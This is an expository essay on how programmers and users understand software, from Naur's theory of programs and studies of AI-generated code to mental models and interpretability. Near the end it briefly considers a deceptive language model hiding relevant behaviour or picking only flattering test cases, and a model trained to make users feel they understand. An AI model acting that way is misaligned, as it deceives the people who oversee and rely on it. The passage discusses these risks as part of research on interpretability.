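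Nancy Pennington (1987), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, distinguished two mental models that a reader can build of a program. A program model covers the steps in the text and the order in which they run, while a situation model covers what those steps achieve in the world. She tested 80 professional programmers on short programs, then had 40 professionals study and modify a longer one. The programmers tended to grasp the order of the steps first. Their task partly determined what dominated their understanding later. A programmer with only a program model could trace the call-blocking app but would lack Naur's first ability.

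David Littman and colleagues (1987), in *Mental Models and Software Maintenance*, recorded ten experienced programmers as they added a feature to a personnel database of about 250 lines. Some read systematically, following data and control through the whole program before they changed anything. Others read only what they thought they needed. The systematic readers modified the program successfully, and the as-needed readers failed because they had missed interactions between its parts. The programmers chose their own strategies, so the better ones may have preferred to read systematically. Reading a whole program is also much easier at 250 lines than at 200,000. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) describes later observations of professionals, who moved back and forth between parts of a system and between levels of abstraction.

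### Code that the programmer did not write

Naur assumed that programmers build a theory of a program while they write it. Many programmers now ask a large language model, a learned model that produces text, to write much of their code. Do they still build a theory of the program?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well programmers understood code they had written themselves, code they had generated with a chat model, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each was given three small Java problems: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one alone, solved another with a chat model's help, and only read the description of the third. The experimenters varied which problem was used for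 each condition and didn't tell participants that a comprehension test would follow.

All the solutions had to pass a set of tests. An experimenter then planted errors in them, for instance by adding one to a number or reversing a condition. Each program that a participant had produced contained four errors, and the unseen one contained five. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, without running it.

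| | Own code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent checking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average seconds per error found | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per error, estimated by the statistical model | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of marked errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants checked their own code about 20% faster than generated code and found about 11% more of the errors in it. These figures compare averages, and the experimenters did not test either separately for significance. They instead tested the number of seconds per error found, which combines speed and success. After adjusting for participants' skill, the task and the order of tasks, they estimated that time per error was 21.7% lower for own code than for generated code (p = 0.043, so chance alone would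 produce a gap this large about one time in 23), and 52.3% lower for generated code than for unseen code (p < 0.001). All three pairwise differences remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

People who generated code therefore understood it much better than they would have understood a stranger's code, but somewhat less well than code they wrote themselves. Programming took 14 and a half minutes on average with the chat model and nearly 25 without it, while checking the code took only half a minute longer when it was generated. On these small tasks, the time saved was much greater than the extra time spent checking, but participants also missed more errors in generated code.

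Error-finding speed also varied with how people used the chat model. Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each final program came from the model's replies, and how much of the task description the participant had pasted into the prompts. Participants who scored higher on either measure tended to find errors more slowly, and those who scored high on both were slower still than the two separate effects would predict. This analysis was exploratory, and people who paste the task and accept the answer may differ from the others in ways such as how interested they are. One participant recalled thinking, "That's a problem for my future self," and stopping as soon as the tests passed.

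The experiment is a weaker test of Naur's claim than it may seem. Participants credited their memory of the original for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code, against 34.3% in generated code. Some of their advantage with their own code therefore came from remembering what they had recently written. Each task also involved writing a single method, a named block of code that does one job, and hardly anyone needs a theory in Naur's sense to maintain one.

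### Changing code without understanding it

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing Naur's third ability. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game resembling noughts and crosses. Some had a coding agent, a language-model program that edits the user's files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code, then extended the game without the agent, for example by adding a reset button and a new way to win.

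The agent's users completed the first task faster and more accurately, but did much worse on the questions (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). But they extended their games about as well as the chatbot's users. Naur would have expected the group with less understanding to be worse at making changes. Balepur and colleagues found that students who started with a better program, or who understood their program better, tended to extend it more successfully. Their explanation is that the agent's users started from better code, which made up for understanding it less. When they compared students whose first versions were equally good, the agent's users did worse.

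The researchers scored the extended games against a list of requirements. Naur's group B could have done well on such a list, since he objected to how its additions fitted the design. None of these experiments measured that fit, and problems from poor patches would have little time to appear in a small game that students extend once. So the result shows that people can make modest changes to well-written code they poorly understand, which Naur didn't deny, but it doesn't show what happens to the code after ten years of such changes.

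Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a related loss in how much programmers learn about a new tool. Fifty-two mostly junior engineers used an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with AI assistance, and then took a quiz. The assisted group scored 17% lower. Engineer's Codex gives the difference as 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01), with the largest gap on debugging questions and no significant gain in speed. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. The quiz covered a library rather than a program the engineers had to maintain, so the results are better evidence about learning a skill than about having a theory.

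Other studies have found little or no difference. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines and asked them to add features, first without the assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they passed 7.2 of 13 automated tests on average, up from 4.2, and finished the first part in half the time. Their comprehension scores were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). They already knew the application when they got Copilot, which should have raised their second score. With only 15 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. One student passed nine tests with Copilot but scored zero out of four on questions about what removing a piece of code would do.

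Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 developers, which found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. Developers who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain their work or apply it elsewhere. Anderson (2026), in *ChatGPT*, watched ten advanced students extend a sizable system, five of them with AI. He found the same problem-solving behaviours in both groups, but the AI users repeatedly handed parts of the work to the AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers reacted 11.2% more slowly to a side task when they had AI help, a sign of higher mental workload, though they rated the difficulty about the same. The experimenters could not compare accuracy because most of the developers answered the comprehension questions so well.

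The results are easier to reconcile if understanding depends on how much a person works on the code, regardless of who or what typed it. In the Copilot study, students with higher comprehension returned 4.7 times as often as the others to code they had just written or inserted. In the web game study, people who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted changes automatically, but they also had stronger backgrounds and still scored below the average of the students who wrote code themselves. Neither study assigned people to be careful, so part of the pattern may be that better programmers take more care.

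Programmers can also get to know code without writing it. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, watched 14 professional developers in Bangladesh build an application with their usual AI tools, then asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find it at all. But two developers who had typed hardly anything were as fast as those who had written everything. Their teams had given the AI written instructions that made it organise code in ways the developers already knew.

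Those two cases count against Naur's more pessimistic view of documents. A written file recorded enough of a team's conventions for an AI to produce code that the team could navigate. But the developers already knew the conventions, so the file didn't have to teach them anything. The cases also show that a programmer can have a theory of a kind of program and apply it to a new program of that kind.

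### Cognitive debt

Naur usually wrote as if each programmer held the whole theory. In a large project nobody does, and what matters is what the team can put together. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) calls the gradual loss of this shared understanding "cognitive debt", and takes its idea of understanding from Naur. The name adapts "technical debt", the extra work that shortcuts in the code create later. A team can have a large cognitive debt even when its code is clean and well tested.

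Storey's example is a team of students in an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and the work had stalled. The students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions, or how the parts were meant to work together. In Naur's terms, the program was dying even though the team that wrote it was still together.

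Storey accepts that developers have always relied on code they only partly understood. She argues that AI makes the gap grow faster, because people who write code themselves, even messy code, have to form some idea of how it works. She gives several warning signs: developers become reluctant to touch parts of the system, changes have results that surprise the person who made them, and team members lose track of who knows what. One of her remedies is to have an AI agent reimplement a feature from scratch, since generating code now takes little effort. This resembles Naur's advice to discard a dead program, although the new version would help only if people worked through its design.

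She also separates cognitive debt from what she calls intent debt, the absence of written goals, constraints and reasons. She recommends recording decisions as the team makes them, because the reasons may be impossible to recover later. This assumes that documents can capture much of Naur's second ability. But a record helps only if the team reads and uses it. She also warns against having an AI write both the code and its explanation, which could leave a team with complete documentation that nobody had thought about.

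*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources. Practitioners described approving code they couldn't explain, and spending four hours on repairs that would have taken ten minutes if someone had understood the system. The review looked at how people describe this lack of understanding and didn't estimate how common it is. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they worked with AI, but that they found and fixed bugs about as often with AI as without it. Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 developers, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards.

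Tavantzis and colleagues define the debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. A team that throws away a prototype after a week may therefore have almost no debt, however little it understood. The debt is also hard to measure, because nobody knows exactly which repairs or changes will be needed. Storey notes that some people think much of this understanding is unnecessary, since managers have always had to trust work they didn't follow in detail. That comparison holds only as long as some person or AI can answer the manager's questions about the details.

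### A program whose parts nobody chose

AI-written code already makes Naur's second ability harder to achieve. A developer can give reasons for the request, but perhaps nobody has reasons for the way the code meets it. Developers can ask the AI, but one practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues complains that it may make up a confident-sounding reason. The code still has names, functions and a familiar structure, so a reader can often work out a good reason for a part even if nobody had one when it was written.

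A learned model has no such structure to read. Suppose the call-blocking app replaced its list with a neural network trained on records of calls that users had reported as nuisances. People would have chosen the records, the network's general design and the measure of success that training was to improve. They could have a theory, in Naur's full sense, of the hand-written training program, but nobody would have chosen the parameters it produced.

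The network's developers would keep the first ability only for the network as a whole. They could say that its output represents how likely a call is to be a nuisance, and where the records came from. They couldn't say what each parameter corresponds to, or point to where the network takes account of a particular fact about calls, such as the time of day. Training determined which facts were relevant, a decision that Naur reserved for somebody who understands the world. Researchers may later discover such correspondences by experiment, whereas Naur's programmer knew them from having made them.

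Engineers could justify a part of the network by its history or by what it does now. Training gave each parameter its value because that reduced the error on the records, but this is true of nearly every parameter, so it explains almost nothing about any particular one. Describing what the part does now is more useful. If removing a group of parameters made the network block hospitals, their contribution to letting hospitals through would be a reason to keep them. Engineers can find this kind of reason even if no author had it in mind first. It doesn't tell them why this arrangement was better than the alternatives, because no one compared any.

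The developers would still have the third ability, but in a different form. If the network blocked hospitals, they could collect more examples of hospital calls and train it again, or put a hand-written list of exceptions in front of it. Either might work, even if they didn't know how the network had gone wrong. But they would lack Naur's ability to see beforehand how the change fits with everything else. The retrained network might also let through call centres whose calling pattern resembled a hospital's, and the developers would have to test for that. A developer who had seen many such networks might guess correctly where to look, and would then have part of a theory, built from experience with similar cases in the way Naur described.

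On Naur's definition, such a network was never alive, because no team ever had the theory of its parts. Anyone who wants a theory has to build it to fit an existing program, which Naur thought should be a last resort. He worried that when people revive an ordinary dead program, their theory may differ from the one its original programmers had. But the network has no earlier theory to recover, so a new one can be judged only by whether it fits what the network does and how it does it.

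## Mental models and how they go wrong

Most people who rely on a program never had a theory of it in Naur's sense. They didn't design it or read its text, and they learned what they know by using it. Psychologists would say they have a mental model of the program, a simplified inner representation that they run in their minds to work out what the program will do. A person can acquire a mental model in minutes, and it can be enough to pass several of the five tests of understanding, but it can also be wrong without the person noticing.

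### Running a model in the mind

A person makes a prediction from a mental model by picturing the system's parts and their connections, then imagining the parts running to see what happens. A user of the call-blocking app might picture a list of numbers, an updater that replaces the list every Thursday, and a checker that compares each incoming number with the list. If a call centre starts using a new number on Monday and rings her on Tuesday, she can work out without being told that the checker won't find the number and her phone will ring. She can also work out that the new list should contain the number by Friday, so the app would then block the same call.

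The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed the general theory in *Mental Models* (1983). *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that people reason by building models of what they know and looking for models that fit a conclusion. Someone who hears that the fork is left of the plate, and the plate left of the knife, can picture the three in a row and see that the fork is left of the knife, without needing a rule of logic about "left of".

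The theory also explains a common mistake. A conclusion follows only if it holds in every model that fits the description, but people often stop at the first one they build. If someone is told that the fork and the plate are both left of the knife, they may picture fork, plate, knife and conclude that the fork is left of the plate. But the order plate, fork, knife fits the description equally well. The app's user pictured an updater that works. An updater that lost its connection a month ago might also fit everything she has seen, and in that model Friday's call gets through.

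In the early 1980s, Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown asked how a model must describe each part of a system to give trustworthy predictions about new situations. In one of their examples, a buzzer, current flows through a coil, magnetising it so that it pulls a metal arm away from a contact. This breaks the circuit, so the coil loses its magnetism, a spring returns the arm to the contact, and the current starts again. The buzzing follows from the descriptions of the coil, arm and spring, although none of those descriptions includes buzzing.

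They made this a rule called "no function in structure", which means that the description of a part must not presuppose what the whole system does. "When the switch is on, current flows" breaks the rule because it is true of a switch in a working lamp but false if a second switch in the same circuit is off. "When the switch is on, current can pass through it" is true in both circuits.

It is easy to make the same mistake about software. Suppose the app's user describes the checker by the app's purpose, as the part that stops nuisance calls. Her predictions will be right on most days, but if a hospital's number gets onto the list by mistake, she will expect the hospital's calls to get through, because a hospital isn't a nuisance. She would predict the fault if she described the checker as the part that blocks any number on the list. A model that breaks the rule tends to fail when something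 has gone wrong, which is often when people need it.

### The models people really have

De Kleer and Brown described what a good mental model would be like. According to Ehrlich, in *The essential role of mental models in HCI*, researchers on human–computer interaction took up mental models in the early 1980s because designers who knew what model users construct could design for it. In 1983, Donald Norman, a psychologist who studied how people use machines, published his observations of the models people actually have. These models were incomplete, and people had little ability to run them. They were also unstable, because people forgot details of systems they hadn't used for a while. People also confused similar devices with one another.

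Some of Norman's examples came from people using pocket calculators. Users pressed the clear key several times when once was enough, and some did so even though they knew it was unnecessary. Norman thought this was often reasonable, since a few extra key presses take less effort than working out whether the machine needs them. The habit also protects people who use several calculators and can't remember how many presses each one needs, but a user who always presses the key several times never learns what one press does.

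Norman also distinguished the user's mental model from the conceptual model that a designer or teacher uses to explain the system. A manual can contain an accurate conceptual model while its readers form a different mental model, so researchers have to find out what readers believe by watching what they do and asking them about it.

### Kieras and Bovair's control panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, noted two strong, conflicting intuitions about whether a mental model of a device's insides helps people operate it. Knowing how something works seems valuable, yet nearly everybody can use a telephone and hardly anyone knows how the telephone network works.

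Their device was a control panel with a power switch, a selector, two push buttons and four lights. A computer simulated the machinery behind it, and the aim was to make one of the lights flash. Twenty people first studied a diagram and a description of the machinery, which borrowed the setting of *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the starship to an energy booster, then to a main and a secondary accumulator. The operator selected which accumulator supplied the phasers, the ship's ray guns. One light showed that the booster was working, another showed that the main accumulator was working, and a third flashed when the phasers fired. The group had to pass a quiz on this before continuing. Another twenty people, the rote group, learned nothing about the machinery.

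Both groups then learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took two tests straight away and a third about a week later.

The people who had studied the diagram learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. Across the three tests, they used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67%. They were also much better at finding shortcuts. For example, if the booster's light stays off, nothing beyond the booster can work, but the procedure had people set the selector and press a firing button before reporting the fault. A week later, the diagram group skipped such unnecessary steps in 48% of the cases where they could, and the rote group in 16%. The diagram group was passing the fourth test of understanding in a small way, by changing a procedure sensibly.

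Learning the diagram and passing the quiz took 19 minutes on average but saved less than 13 minutes of training. Someone who needed only those ten procedures, and didn't mind a few wasted steps, could have learned them faster by rote.

People who had the right model didn't always use it. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers wouldn't fire. The diagram implied that the light meant the accumulator was working, so the phasers had to be broken and switching to the other accumulator was pointless. Yet a week after training, only 11% of the diagram group handled the case correctly, compared with 21% of the rote group. Most people in both groups tried the other accumulator. The diagram group also more often made the mistake of not pressing the first button before deciding that the device couldn't work.

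In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to first make the light flash, using a method that required at least seven. Four of the other five took an average of 26 actions to find a method that required only five. In early attempts, half of the rote group's button presses made no sense given how the device worked (for example, pressing a button with the power off), compared with 11% of the diagram group's.

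By the last round, the two groups' procedures were about equally efficient, but the people who relied on trial and error had decided that the panel was random or unreliable, or that the experimenters were cheating ("You guys are changing the rules"). The panel behaved the same way for both groups, and those with the diagram found it mostly predictable.

### Which knowledge helped

The diagram group had learned an entertaining story, some invented physics, and which control connected to which component. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated the story from the connections. Thirty people had to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations. Some learned how the controls, lights and components connected, and some did not. Within each of these groups, only some had the *Star Trek* story. Those who had the story without the connections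 read at some length about the principles behind phasers, including how crystals control the reaction of matter with antimatter.

The table shows how many actions they tried, on average, before they reached the goal.

| | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Without the connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| With the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections cut the number of actions by about two-thirds or more, and knowing the principles was no substitute. The story made no difference to people who knew the connections. It may have helped the others a little, but with only five people in each of those two groups, the difference could easily be chance.

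To show that this knowledge was sufficient, Kieras wrote a program that contained the diagram as a list of statements, plus a few general rules about how power flows along a path. The program could work out the procedures. It also predicted that people would pause at the steps that required more inference, and the timing of their actions supported this. Few accounts of mental models are precise enough to be tested this way.

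Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how something works helps when it lets a person infer what to do, and that even very superficial knowledge can do this. By this standard, a user of the call-blocking app most needs to know that it works from a list and that the list can be days old. Knowing how the phone stores the list won't help her decide anything.

Kieras and Bovair's conclusion is about operating a device, however, and their panel was simple enough to fit in one diagram. Someone repairing the booster would have needed to know what was inside it. They also pointed out that a model can be so complicated that learning it brings no advantage, and that people who misremember a model may do worse than people who never learned it.

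### How it works and how to use it

A person can know which actions in a program produce which results (a model of use) without knowing what happens in between (a model of the workings). This distinction differs from Pennington's between the program model and the situation model, because programmers get both of those from reading the code. The rote group had only a model of use, which served them well as long as they could remember the procedure and nothing unexpected happened.

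Kieras and Bovair listed when a model of how a device works should help: learning to use a new device, finding a fault, getting a result despite a fault, pursuing a new goal, devising a quicker method, or reconstructing a forgotten one. They suspected that experts seldom use their models otherwise, because they already know a procedure for almost everything. It is therefore hard to tell which kind of model an expert has from everyday performance, and easier to tell from how the expert handles an unusual fault.

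People can also easily confuse their own knowledge of how to operate a device with knowledge of how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker, and treats the question as a request for instructions, not for an account of short-range radio waves. If people use the same words for both kinds of knowledge, they may judge how well they understand a device by how well they can operate it.

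### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave a name to people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain things. In 2002 they called it the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
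2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Using two of the studies, other researchers later calculated that the drop was 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating afterwards would have been lower than about 69% of the ratings beforehand. The drop was smaller for facts (such as a country's capital), film plots and procedures (such as cooking pasta). People therefore judged their knowledge of how to do things more accurately than their knowledge of how things work, which general overconfidence alone would not explain.

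Several things probably lead people to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. They can look at a zip while they think about it, and may mistake what they can see for what they could recall. They can name the main parts, and assume they therefore know how the parts interact. It is also unclear what a complete explanation would contain, whereas a question about a country's capital has one clear answer. And people rarely have to explain mechanisms, so they seldom find out that they can't.

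All of this should apply to programs, which have layers of parts, many of which users can name. Education may not help much. Gaviria and Corredor describe a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics, such as how Wi-Fi works. Programmers may be most at risk of the illusion with the systems they are supposed to know.

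Psychologists agree that the ratings drop but disagree on what the drop means. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* replicated the drop for political policies, with a much larger sample than earlier studies. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, raised the possibility that participants were unsure what they were rating. Some might first rate how well they know what a zip does, then realise that the experimenter meant how it works, and lower their rating without changing their opinion of their own understanding.

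Explaining one thing also makes people less confident that they understand others. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* reports six experiments in which people who explained something such as a zip also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Explaining a zip can't reveal a gap in someone's account of snow, so part of the drop must be a general loss of confidence. A lower rating therefore doesn't show that a person has found what is missing from a particular model. The attempted explanation is more useful than the rating for finding where an account stops holding, because it shows which step the person couldn't supply.

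Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but suspects that scientists may not be so different. He thinks science works anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. Large software teams manage the same way. This requires people to know roughly where their own knowledge ends, so that they know when to ask, and the illusion of explanatory depth makes that harder.

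### Explanations that people only think they understand

Many programs that make predictions about people now come with explanations, which might be expected to improve users' mental models. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the illusion also occurs with such explanations. Participants played private lenders who saw loan applications, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, a learned model that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 100). It used seven facts about each applicant, such as the number of dependents.

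Each prediction came with an explanation in the form of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the things that contributed to it. The method begins with the average risk, which was 32%, and gives every fact a number of percentage points:

predicted risk = 32% + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₇

For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 points. Participants saw contributions like this as red and blue shading in a table of 16 applications. They could load more applications, or invent one and see what the program predicted.

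Each explanation is accurate about its own case, in that the numbers add up to the prediction. But people need a general rule for a mental model, and the contributions can be a poor guide to one because the effect of one fact can depend on another. Suppose a much simpler program calls an applicant risky only if she has a bad credit record and no property, and each of these is true of half the applicants, independently. The average risk is then 25%. For an applicant with both problems, the program predicts 100%, and each fact contributes 37.5 points. For one who has a bad record but owns property, it predicts 0%, yet the bad record still contributes 12.5 points, while the property subtracts 37.5. A lender who has seen only the first applicant may conclude that a bad record adds 37.5 points for everybody, since that explanation doesn't show that the amount depends on whether the applicant owns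 property.

Participants rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the different facts, and a 7 meant they thought they knew the effect of each value and how the facts interacted. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online.

| Average rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
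| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the program decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated their own understanding above level 4 after a few minutes with a table of predictions without explanations. Explanations raised their ratings further. But when they were asked what the program would predict for new applicants, they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the supervised group answered 2.85. Guessing would have got 1.86 right, so people did learn something, but far less than they thought.

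Chromik and colleagues count the fall in ratings from the second row to the last as the illusion, but only part of that fall resembles what Rozenblit and Keil found. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings in the supervised group but not online, where participants stayed confident until they saw their marks. Anyone would lower a rating after getting five or six of eight answers wrong. The online participants also spent much less time on the task, so they may not have tried hard enough to discover that they couldn't explain the program.

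Most of the participants were not experts, but expertise may not help much. Chromik and colleagues describe an earlier study in which even data scientists took charts of this kind at face value and failed to use them to find problems with a model or its data.

### Expecting a language model to be like a person

Users of a language model have even less to build a mental model from. They can't see any parts that they could imagine working, so they have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this.

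Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. They called the pattern in these revisions the human generalisation function.

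For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. For example, an answer about a television comedy didn't affect their estimate for arithmetic. The changes they did make were systematic enough that a small language model trained on the judgements could predict them from the text of the two questions. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. It also predicted that mistakes would change people's minds more often than correct answers. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour hardly affected expectations about difficult chemistry, but a wrong one lowered them.

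Someone who can't answer an easy question probably can't answer a hard one, and someone who can do university physics can usually do school mathematics. Language models have not always followed this pattern. Meta's Llama 2, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed at another with almost the same wording.

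A mismatch like this can make a more capable model less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user tries both, correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, and uses it only for that. She concludes that the second is good at mathematics in general and gives it all three kinds of question. If she asks the second model equal numbers of each kind, it is right two-thirds of the time, while the first is right every time.

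The usual way to evaluate a model is to fix a set of questions and count the correct answers. Vafa and colleagues instead weight each question by how likely people are to give it to that model:

performance in use = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x|f) is the probability that a person gives question x to model f, and t is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They proved that whenever one model can answer everything another can, and neither is always right or always wrong, the weaker one does better under some pattern of use. The proof doesn't show that people actually use models in such a way.

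One study compared eight models released in 2023 by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely than not to be right. It scored lowest for a user to whom errors matter far more, and who would rely on a model only when 99% confident that it was right. This is probably because a capable model gives many right answers, which raise people's confidence in its wrong ones too.

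The evidence for the reversal is weak. At 99%, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. With so much weight on errors, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about questions the model would get wrong. The gap means they were only one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4's errors than in the best-scoring model's. The small language model had also estimated these expectations from the survey, rather than from regular use. Survey participants saw a single answer and didn't know which model had produced it, while people who use a model every day see thousands of answers.

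All eight models are now obsolete and their successors rarely fail at basic arithmetic, so the ranking is of historical interest. The risk it was meant to illustrate remains for any system whose abilities come in a different order from a person's. That risk may increase as failures become rarer, because users then have fewer chances to correct their mental models. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that people's illusions of understanding will grow for a related reason. People tend to think they know what they can easily look up, and AI makes more and more things easy to look up.

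### A program that teaches its user

Unlike a control panel, a language model can discuss itself with the person using it. Kim and colleagues propose using this ability in what they call agentic interpretability, where a language model helps a person understand it over a long conversation. To do so, it builds a mental model of the person, including what that person knows and finds confusing, much as a good teacher would. They contrast this with inspective methods, in which researchers study a network's internals without the model's participation.

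Most of the examples are hypothetical. A chess program could work out which ideas a strong player already understands, then use puzzles to teach a new one that is just within reach. A model that had read a project's entire history could show its developers a pattern they had missed. Researchers could question a model while changing its inner workings, as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations, and compare its description of the effects with what they observed.

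The proposal addresses a weakness of the explanations that Chromik and colleagues tested, which were the same for everybody and did not correct a lender who inferred the wrong general rule. A teacher could ask the lender to predict the next case, notice the mistake and show her a counterexample.

The main objection is that a persuasive teacher may unintentionally teach a false mental model. Kim and colleagues themselves write that "models do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers who use a language fluently but can't state its grammar. Sarkar (2024) goes further and argues that a language model's account of its own output isn't really an explanation, because it doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the output. He grants that such text can help people think critically, but not that it helps them understand the model.

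Learners are badly placed to notice errors in their mental models. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people seem particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. An AI model that can predict what a particular user finds plausible could make this worse. If developers trained it to make users feel that they understood, it would learn to produce that feeling whether or not what it taught was true. Kim and colleagues want to measure whether people can predict what the model will do, or get better results with it, rather than rely on users' feelings.

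They also accept that a deceptive model could leave out the behaviour that matters, so they consider inspective methods a better fit where safety is at stake. They add that a long interrogation would give a dishonest model many chances to contradict itself. But a model can also be consistently wrong about itself, in which case interrogation would reveal no contradiction.

Sarkar's objection is strongest against claims about mechanism. A user can't check a model's claim that it chose a word for a certain reason unless somebody can look inside the model, but she can check claims about its behaviour. If a model tells her that it often overlooks facts in the middle of long documents, she can put a fact there and see whether the model misses it. The claim may be true even if the model can't correctly explain the behaviour, and it would improve her mental model, as knowing the connections did for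 Kieras's participants. The test is more reliable if she chooses the documents herself, because a model that supplied its own test cases could, by accident or design, supply only those that fitted its account.

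## Explanation as a simple and accurate story

A user who has found that a language model overlooks facts in the middle of long documents can work around the problem without knowing its cause. She uses a short description of the model in place of the details. Alex Flint, who writes about AI safety, calls such a description a story. In an essay on how people engineer things, he argued that people understand complicated artifacts through stories, and can't safely trust a sophisticated artifact that lacks them.

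### What makes a story helpful

Flint defines a helpful story as one that is both simple and accurate. An abstraction layer is an artifact together with a helpful story about it. One of his examples is Postgres, a program that stores and retrieves data. Programmers who use it think of the data as tables made of rows. They add a row with one command and get it back with another, without needing to know which bits in the computer's memory hold it.

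How simple a story is depends on who hears it. Flint suggested measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest description that uses concepts the person already has, without counting the length of those concepts' own definitions. He had considered using the length of a complete description, but some things with short descriptions are hard to grasp. A ring, in abstract algebra, takes only a few lines to define, yet students need training to reason about one, while most people easily follow complicated social situations. Joel on Software's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) uses familiar concepts to explain TCP to readers who know nothing about networks. TCP is a set of rules used on the internet to send data reliably over a network that loses and reorders messages. The essay compares it to a company that sends actors from Broadway to Hollywood by car. If an actor doesn't arrive, the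 company sends his identical twin, and if the actors arrive in the wrong order, it rearranges them.

According to Flint, a story is accurate if people can treat the artifact as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. The story should help them build other things with the artifact, which a bare prediction of its behaviour might not do. It should also show, as far as possible, in which direction it is imprecise. "TCP delivers every message" fails this condition, because no message gets through if the cable is cut, and an overloaded network can make delivery very slow. "Whatever TCP delivers is complete and in order, but it may come late or never" is hardly longer and shows where to expect trouble.

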